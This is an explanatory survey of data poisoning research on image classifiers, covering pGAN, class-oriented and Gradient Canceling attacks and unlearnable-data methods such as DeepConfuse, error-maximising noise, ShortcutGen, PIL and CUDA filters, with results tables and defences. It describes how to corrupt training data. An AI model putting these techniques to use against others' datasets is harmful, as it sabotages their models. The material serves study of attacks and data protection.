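The main tests used handwritten 3s and 5s, with the poisoned images labelled as 5s. A screen first checked every training image, genuine or poisoned. It measured the distance from each image to its five nearest neighbours in a random sample of 20 trusted images of the same class, and rejected the image if that distance exceeded a threshold. Muñoz-González and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95% of genuine images.

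With α = 0.1, the classifier's error rose from 2.5% without poison to more than 12% when poison made up 40% of the training set. The classifier trained on 500 images of each digit, and this extreme amount of poison replaced 400 of the genuine 5s. In a similar test with pictures of sneakers and ankle boots, the error started higher, at 4.75%, but the poison raised it by less.

The screen rejected a smaller share of the poisons than of the genuine images whenever α was at least 0.1. The genuine images included some badly written 5s that were far from the rest, but the generator rarely produced such shapes, so its poisons were more typical than the real data. The choice of digits may explain part of this result. Even at α = 0, with no penalty for being conspicuous, the screen rejected relatively few poisons, probably because 3s and 5s are so alike.

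Label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to unaltered images, takes less computation than pGAN. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected it to do more damage than pGAN when the training data wasn't screened. For a fairer comparison, they mislabeled images close to the other class, which would be hard to screen out. In that comparison, pGAN did more damage. It increased only the number of 3s classified as 5s, while label flipping also increased the number of 5s classified as 3s.

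The damage shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images, although the poison stayed at 20%.

### Damaging particular classes

General damage to a classifier may be difficult when the training set is large, but an attacker may only need one kind of mistake. In another pGAN test, the victim classifier was trained on 10,000 images of all ten digits, while the attacker's classifier was trained only on 3s and 5s. With 4% poison, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. The 4% figure makes the dose look smaller than it was, because it amounts to 400 images with the same label in a dataset with roughly 1,000 images per digit.

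Zhao and Lao developed two attacks of this type in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020). The first makes the classifier assign as many inputs as possible to a single class, which they call the supplanter. The second ruins the classifier's ability to recognize one class while sparing the others. They used the classifier's gradients directly instead of training a generator.

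For the first attack, Zhao and Lao took an image from any class other than the supplanter and changed its pixels to raise the logit of its true class and lower the supplanter's. They then labelled it as the supplanter. This is the opposite of making an adversarial example, since the image becomes easier for the classifier to recognise correctly. Suppose the logits start at 4 for the true class, 1 for the supplanter and 0 for a third class. If the attack changes them to 6, −1 and 0, the supplanter trails the true class by 7 instead of 3, so training has to change the network more before it predicts the false label. Zhao and Lao hypothesised that this would expand the region of inputs classified as the supplanter as far as possible.

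In Zhao and Lao's most dramatic result, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 74.87% accuracy to 6.73%, and 85.60% of images from other classes were newly assigned to the supplanter class. As in Yang and colleagues' tests, the network was retrained on a single poison and nothing else, but the design of the poison still mattered. In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, their attack raised the error from 20% to about 70% within 20 passes, while label flipping and the direct gradient method added only about eight points in 50 passes.

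They also updated a trained network with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a mix of poison and clean data. At the higher doses of poison, the error and the share of images pushed into the supplanter class both passed 50%, about 25 points above label flipping. When "airplane" was the supplanter, automobiles and ships were hard to push into that class. The attack worked best with small training sets.

The second attack needs poison from every class. For an attack on trucks, Zhao and Lao altered truck images as before and labelled them "airplane". They made images from the other nine classes more typical and kept the correct labels, so that training would reinforce those classes. Half of the 1,000 images were poison. The share of trucks recognised correctly fell by 51.14 points, and no other class fell by more than 5.27. Flipping the labels of only the truck images lowered accuracy on trucks by just 8.01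 points. Flipping labels in every class lowered it by 18.42 points, but accuracy on deer fell by 32.65.

On ImageNet, 100 poisons among 1,000 clean images lowered recognition of the chosen class by 62 points. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the clean images averaged one per class. These results are most relevant to systems that regularly update a trained network on small batches of new data. They are much less informative about a network trained from scratch on a large dataset.

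### Training from scratch on a full dataset

In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested general damage under those harder conditions. After the attack was complete, they trained a new classifier on the full set of clean training images plus 3% poison. Their generator also kept more of the two-level problem than pGAN did. They alternated one generator update with 20 ordinary training steps of the classifier, and the generator's gradient included how the trained parameters respond to poison. To avoid building the huge matrix of second derivatives, they used conjugate gradient, which solves large systems of equations through repeated multiplication.

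Their generator received an image and its label, and left the label unchanged. Before the attack, they trained it to reproduce genuine images. Without this pretraining, the poison looked unnatural and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by only 0.41 points, compared with 1.11 points with it. Unlike in pGAN, making the poison less conspicuous therefore didn't reduce the damage, perhaps because pretraining gave the generator a better starting point.

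Lu and colleagues also ran pGAN in this setting. It raised the convolutional network's error by 0.74 points, compared with ten points in the test with 3s and 5s. The smaller dose of poison and the much larger training set probably account for most of the difference.

Lu and colleagues also trained a generator to raise the victim's training loss instead of its loss on separate clean images, so the attacker's goal was the exact reverse of the victim's. pGAN's stand-in objective has the same form when α is 0. This variant barely affected logistic regression and made the convolutional network slightly more accurate. The poison alone can cause a high training loss, even when the classifier does well on everything else. pGAN may have done better partly because of its discriminator or its freedom to choose labels, but Lu and colleagues did not separate these effects.

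Label flipping is still a common way to study general damage, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), but it had almost no effect when Lu and colleagues tested it. Even when they added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the convolutional network lost only 0.07 points. A network can learn the correct labels despite a lot of noise, as long as those labels still form a clear pattern.

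An attacker who didn't know the victim's design could still do damage by choosing the right surrogate. The three-layer network lost 1.47 points when the poison was made against the convolutional network, nearly as much as when it was made against the three-layer network itself. It lost only 0.12 points when the surrogate was logistic regression.

### How much poison a bad classifier needs

Weak results could mean that the attacks were poor or that the task was impossible. In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two by working backwards. They first chose parameters that made a classifier perform badly, and then asked whether any poison could make training end there. Training can only settle where the gradient of the loss is zero. The poison therefore has to cancel the gradient that the clean data produce at the chosen parameters:

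g(clean) + ε · g(poison) = 0,

where each g is an average gradient and ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, adjusts the poisons' pixels until this sum is as close to zero as possible. Because the bad parameters stay fixed, the attacker doesn't have to simulate retraining.

An attacker can shift some models arbitrarily far with very little poisoned data. Least-squares fitting minimises squared distances, so an example's influence on the fit grows without limit as the example moves away. An average is a least-squares fit, which is why one distant point could move the boundary on the number line any distance.

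The usual loss for classifiers limits the pull. Take logistic regression with two classes, and let t be the score that the bad classifier gives to a poison's label. The poison helps to hold the parameters in place with a strength of

t / (1 + eᵗ).

This is small when t is close to zero and also when t is large, because the classifier then already fits the poison and has almost nothing to learn from it. The maximum is about 0.28, at t near 1.28. If the clean data pull in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least half as many poisons as clean examples, however cleverly the poisons are designed.

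For deep networks, a similar calculation gives a minimum ratio of poisons to clean images, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. Lu and colleagues chose bad parameters for five combinations of dataset and classifier. Using the two-class formula, which predicted their results best, they estimated that reproducing those parameters would take 0.98 to 2.48 poisons per clean image. The proven minimum is about a quarter of the estimate for ten classes, and smaller still for the 200-class dataset TinyImageNet, but even that is well above 3%.

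An attacker with a 3% poisoning budget can still do some damage. Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for the 2022 generator. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-34 with a clean accuracy of 66.65% lost 13.22 points, compared with 4.42. Much of the weakness of the earlier results was therefore due to the attacks used. But adding more poison brought diminishing returns. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only to 18.33 points.

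The MNIST results show how the attacks compare at 3% poison.

| Attack | Logistic regression: points lost | Three-layer network: points lost | Convolutional network: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Generator that raises the training loss | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| pGAN | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| Generator of Lu and colleagues (2022) | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Gradient Canceling | about 23 | 6.10 | 9.55 |
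| Gradient Canceling, pixel values kept in the normal range | 11.28 | 3.25 | 5.87 |

The strongest results in the table depend on pixel values outside the range of the clean images, which a simple check could catch. Keeping the values in range removes between a third and a half of the damage, but the rest is still more than twice the damage from any of the generators. Gradient Canceling optimises the pixels of each poison directly, without a generator, so this progress came from a better objective and not from better generators.

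### Later attacks and the access they need

Many developers now take a feature extractor, a network someone else has already trained to summarise images as lists of numbers, and train only a final linear layer on their own labelled data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poison could damage that layer while the extractor stayed fixed. With 3% poison, Gradient Canceling lowered the classifier's accuracy by 29.54 points when its labelled images were the ones the extractor had trained on, and by 39.35 points when they came from a new dataset.

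Those poisons looked like noise, with pixel values far larger than normal. When the researchers added a penalty for differing from real images, the losses fell to 2.50 and 4.40 points. They then went back to using a generator, first calculating which lists of features would do the most harm to the final layer, which is much simpler than designing whole images. A decoder, trained to reverse the extractor, turned those features into images. This worked better than optimising the pixels under the same kind of constraint.

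In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) made a network useless with very little poison. Their attacker watches the network's parameters throughout training and makes new poison at every step. The attacker uses a separate sample of similar data to estimate the gradient that clean images would produce, then shifts that gradient in a harmful direction. The attacker then searches for images whose gradient is as close as possible to the shifted one and adds them to the batch.

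When poison made up 1% of each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to the level of random guessing in three of four runs. All the poisons had valid pixel values, but the attack was weaker when they also had to stay close to real images. A person who uploads pictures to a website would not have this attacker's view of the training process, though a participant in a shared training project, who receives the current model and sends back data, might come closer.

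The result also depended on how the victim trained. The collapse occurred with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, a widely used alternative that rescales each update. With Adam and 1% poison, the small network's best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%. At 20% poison it reached 62.1%, but took 22 passes through the data instead of four. For the owner of a large model, the extra training could cost more than the lost accuracy.

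## How can a generator make a whole dataset useless for training?

Adding 3% poison to CIFAR-10, even with Gradient Canceling, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by less than 14 points. Someone who can alter every training image can do far more damage with changes that are hard to see, and without changing any labels. Outsiders rarely have that access, but the owner of the data does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, treat such unlearnable data as a form of protection, because anyone who trains on copies gets a poor classifier. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, describe a similar use, in which an organisation agrees to release internal data for outside review but doesn't want the recipients to build a working model from it.

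### DeepConfuse and its imagined victim

Feng and colleagues' system, DeepConfuse, trains two networks. The generator takes a training image and outputs a perturbation, using the tanh formula to keep every pixel within the perturbation bound. The other network is an imagined victim, which trains on the altered images with their correct labels. The goal is the two-level problem again, with the generator's parameters ξ in place of the poison:

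choose ξ to maximise L(clean images, θ(ξ)), where θ(ξ) is the θ that minimises L(altered images, θ).

The obvious procedure is to alternate, giving the victim one training step on altered images and then adjusting the generator to raise the victim's loss on clean ones. Feng and colleagues found that neither network settles down this way. They borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, which is to separate the two kinds of update. Each round works as follows:

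1. Start a new victim with random parameters and train it on altered images while the generator stays fixed. Record the victim's parameters and its batch of images at every step.
2. Go back to the first recorded step and calculate where one training step would take the victim if the current generator altered the images. This is the pseudo-update, θ′ = θ − α∇L(f(x + g(x), θ), y), where f is the victim, g the generator and α the step size.
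3. Measure the loss of the victim with parameters θ′ on the same images without any perturbation, and adjust the generator to raise it.
4. Do the same for every other recorded step, then begin a new round.

Since θ′ depends on g(x), the gradient of the clean loss passes back through the training step to the generator. pGAN leaves out this link between the poison and the clean loss. The recorded path also covers the victim's whole training from a random start, and it stays fixed while the generator is updated. Feng and colleagues ran 500 rounds. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so they also wrote a version that updates a copy of the generator while the victim trains, then replaces the generator with that copy at the end of the round.

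They then trained new classifiers on the altered data and tested them on clean images. The last column gives the accuracy when the classifier received only the noise made for each test image.

| Images | Perturbation bound (share of pixel range) | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after altered training | Accuracy on noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 99.32% | 0.25% | 95.15% |
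| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 77.28% | 28.77% | 72.98% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 10% | 88.5% | 54.2% | 93.00% |

The MNIST bound is large, and accuracy there dropped suddenly only once the bound passed 15%. With two classes, 54.2% accuracy is close to guessing. The 0.25% accuracy on MNIST is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network must still be able to tell digits apart but attach the wrong labels to them.

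An attacker can also choose which wrong labels the classifier gives. To do this, step 3 lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Feng and colleagues chose the next digit as the wrong class for each digit, with 0 following 9. The resulting classifier gave the chosen wrong digit for 79.7% of clean test images and the correct digit for 1.48%.

The results for noise alone suggest that the attack works by making the classifier learn to predict the label from the noise, which clean test images don't have. Random forests and support vector machines trained on the altered digits also did badly, so the damage wasn't specific to neural networks.

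A faint pattern can outweigh the picture. Feng and colleagues suspected that this happens because networks add up their inputs in a roughly linear way, and a rough calculation supports them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the owner raises or lowers each one by 8/255, following a random pattern that is the same for the whole class, and the classifier adds the values up with matching signs. The noise then contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to the sum. The picture's own values mostly cancel out, contributing only about 14 if they typically differ from their average by 0.25.

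### Noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it

In 2021 two research groups published simpler methods that need no generator. Huang and colleagues made each training image easier to classify. This error-minimising noise rests on the intuition, as Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, that a network whose loss is already small has nothing left to learn from the data. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 99% has a loss of only 0.01, so it barely moves the parameters. The owner solves

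choose θ and δ to minimise L(f(x + δ, θ), y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

*Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) adapts the method to speech recordings and describes it as two nested loops. The inner loop changes the noise to lower a surrogate's loss, and the outer loop trains the surrogate on the noisy data. As the surrogate comes to rely on patterns in the noise, the inner loop strengthens those patterns.

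Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite by adding noise that maximises error. They trained a network on clean data, froze it, and ran 250 steps of PGD on every training image to raise the loss for its correct label. They then trained a new victim network on the altered images with their correct labels. This method avoids the two-level problem because the search never simulates the victim's training.

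In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 94.56% accuracy. Training on images altered by at most 8/255 lowered accuracy to 90.52% with random noise, 31.10% with DeepConfuse, 19.85% with error-minimising noise and 6.25% with error-maximising noise.

On the full ImageNet, the same method was less effective, lowering accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. A class-targeted version, which pushes all images of one class towards the same wrong class, lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues think the untargeted search pushes images into a few of the 1,000 classes. The noise would then be a poor predictor of the label, and the victim model could learn to classify images without relying on it.

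### Why the correct label does harm

Defenders train on adversarial examples with correct labels to make classifiers harder to fool, but here the same combination ruins a classifier by teaching it to associate the features of one class with the label of another. For example, a photograph of a dog is altered until the frozen network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog, and the label is still "dog", but the alteration has added faint features that networks use to recognise cats. A new network trained on thousands of these pictures learns that cat features mean "dog", and it then labels clean photographs of cats as dogs.

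Fowl and colleagues tested this account and found that the victims confused the same pairs of classes as the frozen network had. The victims classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise. When the researchers replaced each correct label with the frozen network's wrong answer, so that the altered dog was labelled "cat", accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The useful information was in the altered images and not just the labels, because a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers labelled in the same way learned much less about CIFAR-10. A victim can't relabel the images as a defence, since that requires the frozen network or the clean data needed to train one.

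Adversarial training, used as a defense, differs because it makes new perturbations at every stage to target the network's current weaknesses, so no fixed pattern stays attached to a label. The strength of the search for perturbations also matters. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that adversarial examples made with 250 steps of PGD spoil training, while those made with 20 steps don't.

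### ShortcutGen and its untrained discriminator

DeepConfuse is slow because it trains a new victim in every round. *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues, 2022) replaces the victim with a network, called the discriminator, whose random parameters are never trained. The paper's generator, ShortcutGen, learns to add noise that makes this network give the correct label. Training ShortcutGen took 2.5 hours, compared with 10 days for DeepConfuse on the same graphics processor. Once trained, ShortcutGen alters each new image in one pass, without needing its label.

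With a well-trained discriminator, the poison lowered the victim's accuracy by only 2%. Van Vlijmen and colleagues suspect that a trained network leads the generator to features that are useful for recognising the class. The easiest way to raise a trained network's confidence that an image shows a dog is to strengthen the image's dog features, and a victim can learn from those. Zhao and Lao did much the same on purpose to protect some classes, by making their images more typical. A random network hasn't learned any dog features, so the generator has to produce an arbitrary pattern for the class that makes the network output "dog".

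Fowl and colleagues also added features that a trained network recognises, but their attack succeeded because the features belonged to the wrong class. In their relabelling test, the victim learned a good deal from nearly the same images once the features and labels agreed, which shows how much the attack depends on the mismatch.

### What early stopping recovers

A network may learn something useful before the noise dominates its training. A victim who regularly tests the network on clean images during training can keep the version that scored best, which is called early stopping. Van Vlijmen and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both after 60 passes through the data and at its peak.

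| Poison | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy (pass) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.09% | 94.17% (58) |
| DeepConfuse | 13.34% | 32.55% (1) |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 9.14% | 50.52% (2) |
| ShortcutGen, basic | 10.45% | 60.96% (4) |
| ShortcutGen, trained with augmentation | 36.04% | 39.19% (36) |
| Both ShortcutGen versions combined | 6.42% | 41.02% (2) |

Early stopping recovers the most accuracy against basic ShortcutGen, though the result is still 33 points below clean training. It recovers this much because most victims augment their images with random cropping and flipping, which helps them keep their accuracy in the first few passes. When van Vlijmen and colleagues applied augmentation while training the generator, the victim's peak accuracy fell but its final accuracy rose. Combining the two kinds of noise gave the lowest final accuracy in the table and a peak of 41%. Error-minimising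 noise gave a lower peak than any of these, at 24.3%.

Early stopping only works if the victim has some clean images to test on. On altered images, the network's accuracy would keep climbing towards 100%, and the victim would see no reason to stop.

ShortcutGen did poorly on pictures unlike those it had trained on. The combined version, trained on CIFAR-10, lowered final accuracy on MNIST from 100% to 86.59% and on a subset of ImageNet from 89.6% to 85.4%. A generator that doesn't receive labels must recognise the classes itself to give each one its own noise. Van Vlijmen and colleagues found that its internal features separated the CIFAR-10 classes fully, the MNIST classes less well and the ImageNet classes least, and that the damage followed the same order.

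### Is the noise really a shortcut?

A shortcut is an easily learned feature that predicts the labels in the training set but not in clean data. The usual explanation of unlearnable data is that the noise provides a shortcut. Many researchers have also described this shortcut as linear, meaning that even a single-layer classifier could use it.

Liu and colleagues applied this idea directly, making poison with only a linear classifier. Their method, PIL, optimises each perturbation so that the classifier can predict the class from the noise alone but gives nearly equal scores to all classes for the picture. Poisoning CIFAR-10 took about 40 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for Fowl and colleagues' noise. The poison reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.11% to 12.77%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 89.54% to 20.32%.

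They also moved the noise from training images to randomly chosen clean test images. A classifier trained on PIL data then predicted the class the noise came from 96.36% of the time, regardless of the picture. The rate was 99.52% for autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule computes each pixel from earlier neighbours. But it was only 17.97% for a version of error-minimising noise designed to survive adversarial training, so noise that signals a class on any image can't fully explain how every method works.

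Zhu and colleagues found problems with the linear part of the explanation. Linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data still scored over 30% on clean images, while deep networks dropped to as little as 10%. If the noise were only a linear shortcut, it should harm simple classifiers at least as much as deep ones. A linear classifier also separates images with autoregressive noise less well than clean ones. A two-layer network trained on those noisy images scored 56.75%, about the same as after clean training, while a ResNet-18 scored 17.41%. Together with the test in which Liu and colleagues moved the noise, these results suggest a shortcut that only deeper networks can learn.

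Zhu and colleagues proposed a different measure, mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one quantity from another. They estimated it between a victim's internal features for clean images and its features for the altered versions. The estimate was 0.71 without noise, 0.67 with random noise and between 0.50 and 0.64 with nine kinds of poison. Across random noise and the nine poisons, larger drops in mutual information tended to go with larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Excluding random noise and the researchers' own method, which they designed to lower mutual information, reduces the correlation to 0.57.

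An experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better support. When they added a penalty on mutual information to error-minimising noise, the victim's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. Their full method reduced accuracy to 9.95% for a ResNet-18 and 17.82% for the two-layer network. Still, mutual information describes the damage more than its cause. A victim that predicts the label from the noise will represent clean and altered images differently, so the measure is compatible with the shortcut explanation.

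Another explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that unlearnable data makes a deep network behave more like a linear one and so less able to learn complex features. They measured linearity by the accuracy a network loses to the fast gradient sign method, whose single step works best on nearly linear functions. A network trained on half clean and half PIL data lost 67.6 points to an attack of size 2/255, compared with 49.5 points for one trained on the clean half alone. All eight methods they tested increased this loss. But the network trained on the mixture was also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 89.73% against 87.69%. A network can therefore become more linear by this measure without becoming less accurate, which makes it doubtful that linearisation causes the damage.

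There is good evidence that most of these methods work by adding noise that encodes the label, so that the victim model can learn to predict the label from the noise. This encoding does not have to be linear.

### Generators for images they have never seen

A linear classifier can make effective poison in under a minute, so speed is no longer a strong reason to train a generator. A generator is still useful when new pictures keep arriving. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) gives social media as an example. Noise made for one dataset loses much of its effect on another, and an owner can't easily recompute all the noise each time someone posts a photograph.

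*Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with two changes to training. One network alters the style of the training pictures, so the generator must produce noise that also works outside its original dataset. A separate loss compares each perturbation with a learned description of every class and rewards a match with the correct one. Like PIL, this loss makes the noise identify the class by itself, so the noise depends less on what the picture shows.

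Li and colleagues tested new styles, classes, image sizes and victim designs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, they report accuracy no better than guessing (10% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 1% for CIFAR-100), both on the original dataset and on datasets with different classes. This is a large improvement on ShortcutGen, which hardly affected unfamiliar datasets.

In *T2UE*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a generator that doesn't need the picture, only a description such as "a photo of a cat" and some random numbers. They point out that people who can't run a protection method themselves must otherwise upload their private photographs to a service that can. They trained the generator against CLIP, a pair of networks that converts images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. The generator learned to produce noise that makes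 an image match its caption more closely.

Noise made without any photographs lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.34% to 13.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.98% to 1.82% on CIFAR-100. A VGG-11, an older design, still reached 28.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method also disrupted training on captioned photographs. On Flickr30k, the share of images for which a model ranked the right caption in its top ten fell from 49.3% to 18.2%. Error-minimising noise, which requires the photographs, lowered it to 5.5%.

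This success complicates the lesson from ShortcutGen, because CLIP is a trained network and the noise pushes towards the correct description. T2UE probably succeeds anyway because its generator never receives the picture, so it can't strengthen features already there. It gives all cats similar noise whatever the photographs show, which makes the noise an easy way for a model to identify the class.

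Other recent generators include *DiffUE* (2026), which makes its noise with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it by removing noise in steps. Its poison, made against a ResNet-18, lowered the accuracy of three other network designs more than the competing methods did. *MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) handles images that carry several labels at once. *MUGEN* (2026) lists unlearnable versions of text, time series, three-dimensional shapes and graphs.

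### Comparing the latest results

Small differences between these methods mean little because results for the same method vary widely between papers. Fowl and colleagues reported 7.25% test accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with their class-targeted noise. For the same noise, Van Vlijmen and colleagues measured 9.14%, Ma and colleagues 10.78%, Liu and colleagues 19.11%, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, 31.41%. All five used the same kind of network and dataset, so the differences probably come from how each group trained its models and regenerated the noise.

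Almost every recent method brings an undefended classifier close to guessing, so the competition has moved to classifiers that defend themselves. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, found that existing noise stops working after a filter removes the fine detail from the images, and they trained a generator to spread its signal more widely. Wang and colleagues had the same aim but used searches instead of a generator. Their method, DUNE, combines two changes:

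- PGD alters the pixels of each image, by at most 8/255, so that five saved versions of a network see a different class. The wrong class is always three places further along the list.
- A second search shifts the red, green and blue levels of all images in a class by amounts chosen to produce the same wrong answer.

A ResNet-18 trained on DUNE data without a defence scored 13.26% on CIFAR-10, which is unremarkable. Its accuracy averaged 23.29% across that case and seven defences, compared with averages of 39.58% to 74.11% for 12 other methods. The colour shift accounted for much of this difference, because compression and similar defences mainly remove fine detail. But DUNE adds the shift on top of the usual 8/255 perturbation, so it changes the images more than many other methods do. The best defence, which cleans the images with a diffusion model, raised accuracy to 57.49%.

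Once other people have copied a picture, its owner can't update the noise on it, but a victim who trains on the copies can try new defences for years. Zhang and colleagues found that most such protections have been tested only against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

### When some of the data stays clean

Except in the test of linearity, the experiments on unlearnable data so far had noise in every training image. In practice, the victim may also have clean images from before the protection began or from other sources. Fowl and colleagues compared victims trained only on a clean portion of a dataset with victims trained on that portion and an altered version of the rest.

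| Clean share | CIFAR-10: clean images only | CIFAR-10: with altered images | ImageNet: clean images only | ImageNet: with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

When 10% of the training data was clean, a classifier that would otherwise have scored 6% reached 85%. The altered images neither helped nor harmed it much. This is a partial success for an owner who wants to protect their pictures, since the classifier gained almost nothing from them, but a failure for an attacker who wants to ruin someone else's classifier.

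Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with PIL. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than 80% of the images carried noise, and adding 45,000 altered images helped the victim less than adding 5,000 clean ones. They explain this with the gradients. Let a be the altered share of the data, g(clean) and g(altered) the average gradients of the two parts, and η the step size. One training step changes the loss on clean data by about

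−η · g(clean) · [a · g(altered) + (1 − a) · g(clean)].

The two measured gradients were nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero, which leaves about −η(1 − a)|g(clean)|². The altered images then slow down learning from the clean ones but don't reverse it. At a = 0.8, each step makes about a fifth of the usual progress, and the victim can make up for that by training longer.

There is at least one counterexample to Liu and colleagues' claim that this is a fundamental property of unlearnable data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a classifier trained on the clean half of a dataset scored 91.16%, and adding the altered half lowered that to 69.68%. Gradients at right angles can't explain a loss of 21 points, so some kinds of noise evidently interfere with learning from clean images. A victim who could tell the two halves apart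 would do better to discard the altered half.

The overall share of altered images also matters less when an owner wants to protect only one class. When Liu and colleagues altered a single class, most of the damage fell on that class. Fowl and colleagues tried this with face recognition, altering only the photographs of certain people. Accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, compared with 16% for error-minimising noise. This protects someone only if the victim has few unaltered photographs of them. If 10% of the images are unaltered, the victim still has 500 per class in CIFAR-10, but only five of a person with 50 photographs online.

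## How do image filters spoil training data?

Most methods for making data unlearnable add noise to each image and limit how much any pixel can change. An owner can instead run the images through a filter such as a blur, which may change the pixels far more but leaves the images recognisable to people.

### Convolution by hand

Many image filters use an operation called convolution. The filter is a small grid of weights, called a kernel. To compute a new pixel, the computer centres the kernel on the old one, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. It then moves the kernel along by one pixel and repeats. (Strictly speaking, convolution flips the kernel first, but neural-network software usually skips that step.)

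The simplest blur has a 3×3 kernel whose weights are all 1/9, so each new pixel is the average of a 3×3 square. Suppose an image is black (0) on the left and bright (90) on the right. At the last black column, the square covers six black pixels and three bright ones, so the new value is 3 × 90/9 = 30. At the first bright column, it is 60. A row of 0, 0, 90, 90 becomes 0, 30, 60, 90, which turns the sharp edge into a ramp. The blur doesn't change areas of uniform brightness.

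The layers of a convolutional network apply convolution, the same operation that many image filters use, with weights learned in training. This makes the network well suited to detecting the traces a filter leaves.

### A secret filter for each class

In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) generated a random kernel for each class and applied it to every training image of that class, leaving the labels correct. For CIFAR-10 they used 3×3 kernels, with one randomly chosen weight set to 1 and the other eight drawn at random between 0 and a blur parameter of 0.3. They divided each filtered image by its largest value to bring the pixels back into range. The data's owner keeps the key used to generate the random numbers secret and deletes the original images.

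The eight small weights average 0.15, so they total about 1.2 and together contribute slightly more to each pixel than the large weight does. A higher blur parameter makes the poison stronger and the pictures blurrier.

Two filters can mark the same edge differently. Suppose the filter weights are (0.1, 1, 0.3) for cat pictures and (0.3, 1, 0.1) for dog pictures, and a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90. The four middle values become 0, 27, 117, 126 in a cat picture and 0, 9, 99, 126 in a dog picture. Dividing by the largest value gives 0, 0.21, 0.93, 1 and 0, 0.07, 0.79, 1. Every edge like this one has the first profile in the cat pictures and the second in the dog pictures, so a network can tell the classes apart without learning what a cat looks like.

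Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether blurring alone lowers accuracy by applying the same filter to every class. A ResNet-18 trained on those images scored 90.47% on clean test images, compared with 94.66% after training on clean images. When each class had its own filter, the score was 18.48%. The network had learned to recognise the filters, so its accuracy rose to 99.91% when they blurred each test image with its own class's filter and fell to 2.53% when they used the next class's filter.

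Sadasivan and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which the two classes are round clouds of points. The best boundary between the clean clouds is flat. Filtering each class differently stretches the clouds in different ways, so the best boundary between them becomes curved. The researchers proved that, whatever filter one class has, the data owner can find a filter for the other that makes this curved boundary less accurate on clean data than the flat one.

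The method needs no surrogate and no training. Filtering CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds, compared with 0.4 hours for error-minimising noise.

### Why training against small noise fails

Adversarial training, in which the victim keeps adding new worst-case noise to the images, defeats many poisons made of small added noise. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 13.20% to 88.62% against error-minimising noise, but accuracy against CUDA reached only 44.40%.

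| Images | Clean training | CUDA | CUDA with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66% | 18.48% | 44.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27% | 12.69% | 34.34% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 80.66% | 8.96% | 38.68% |

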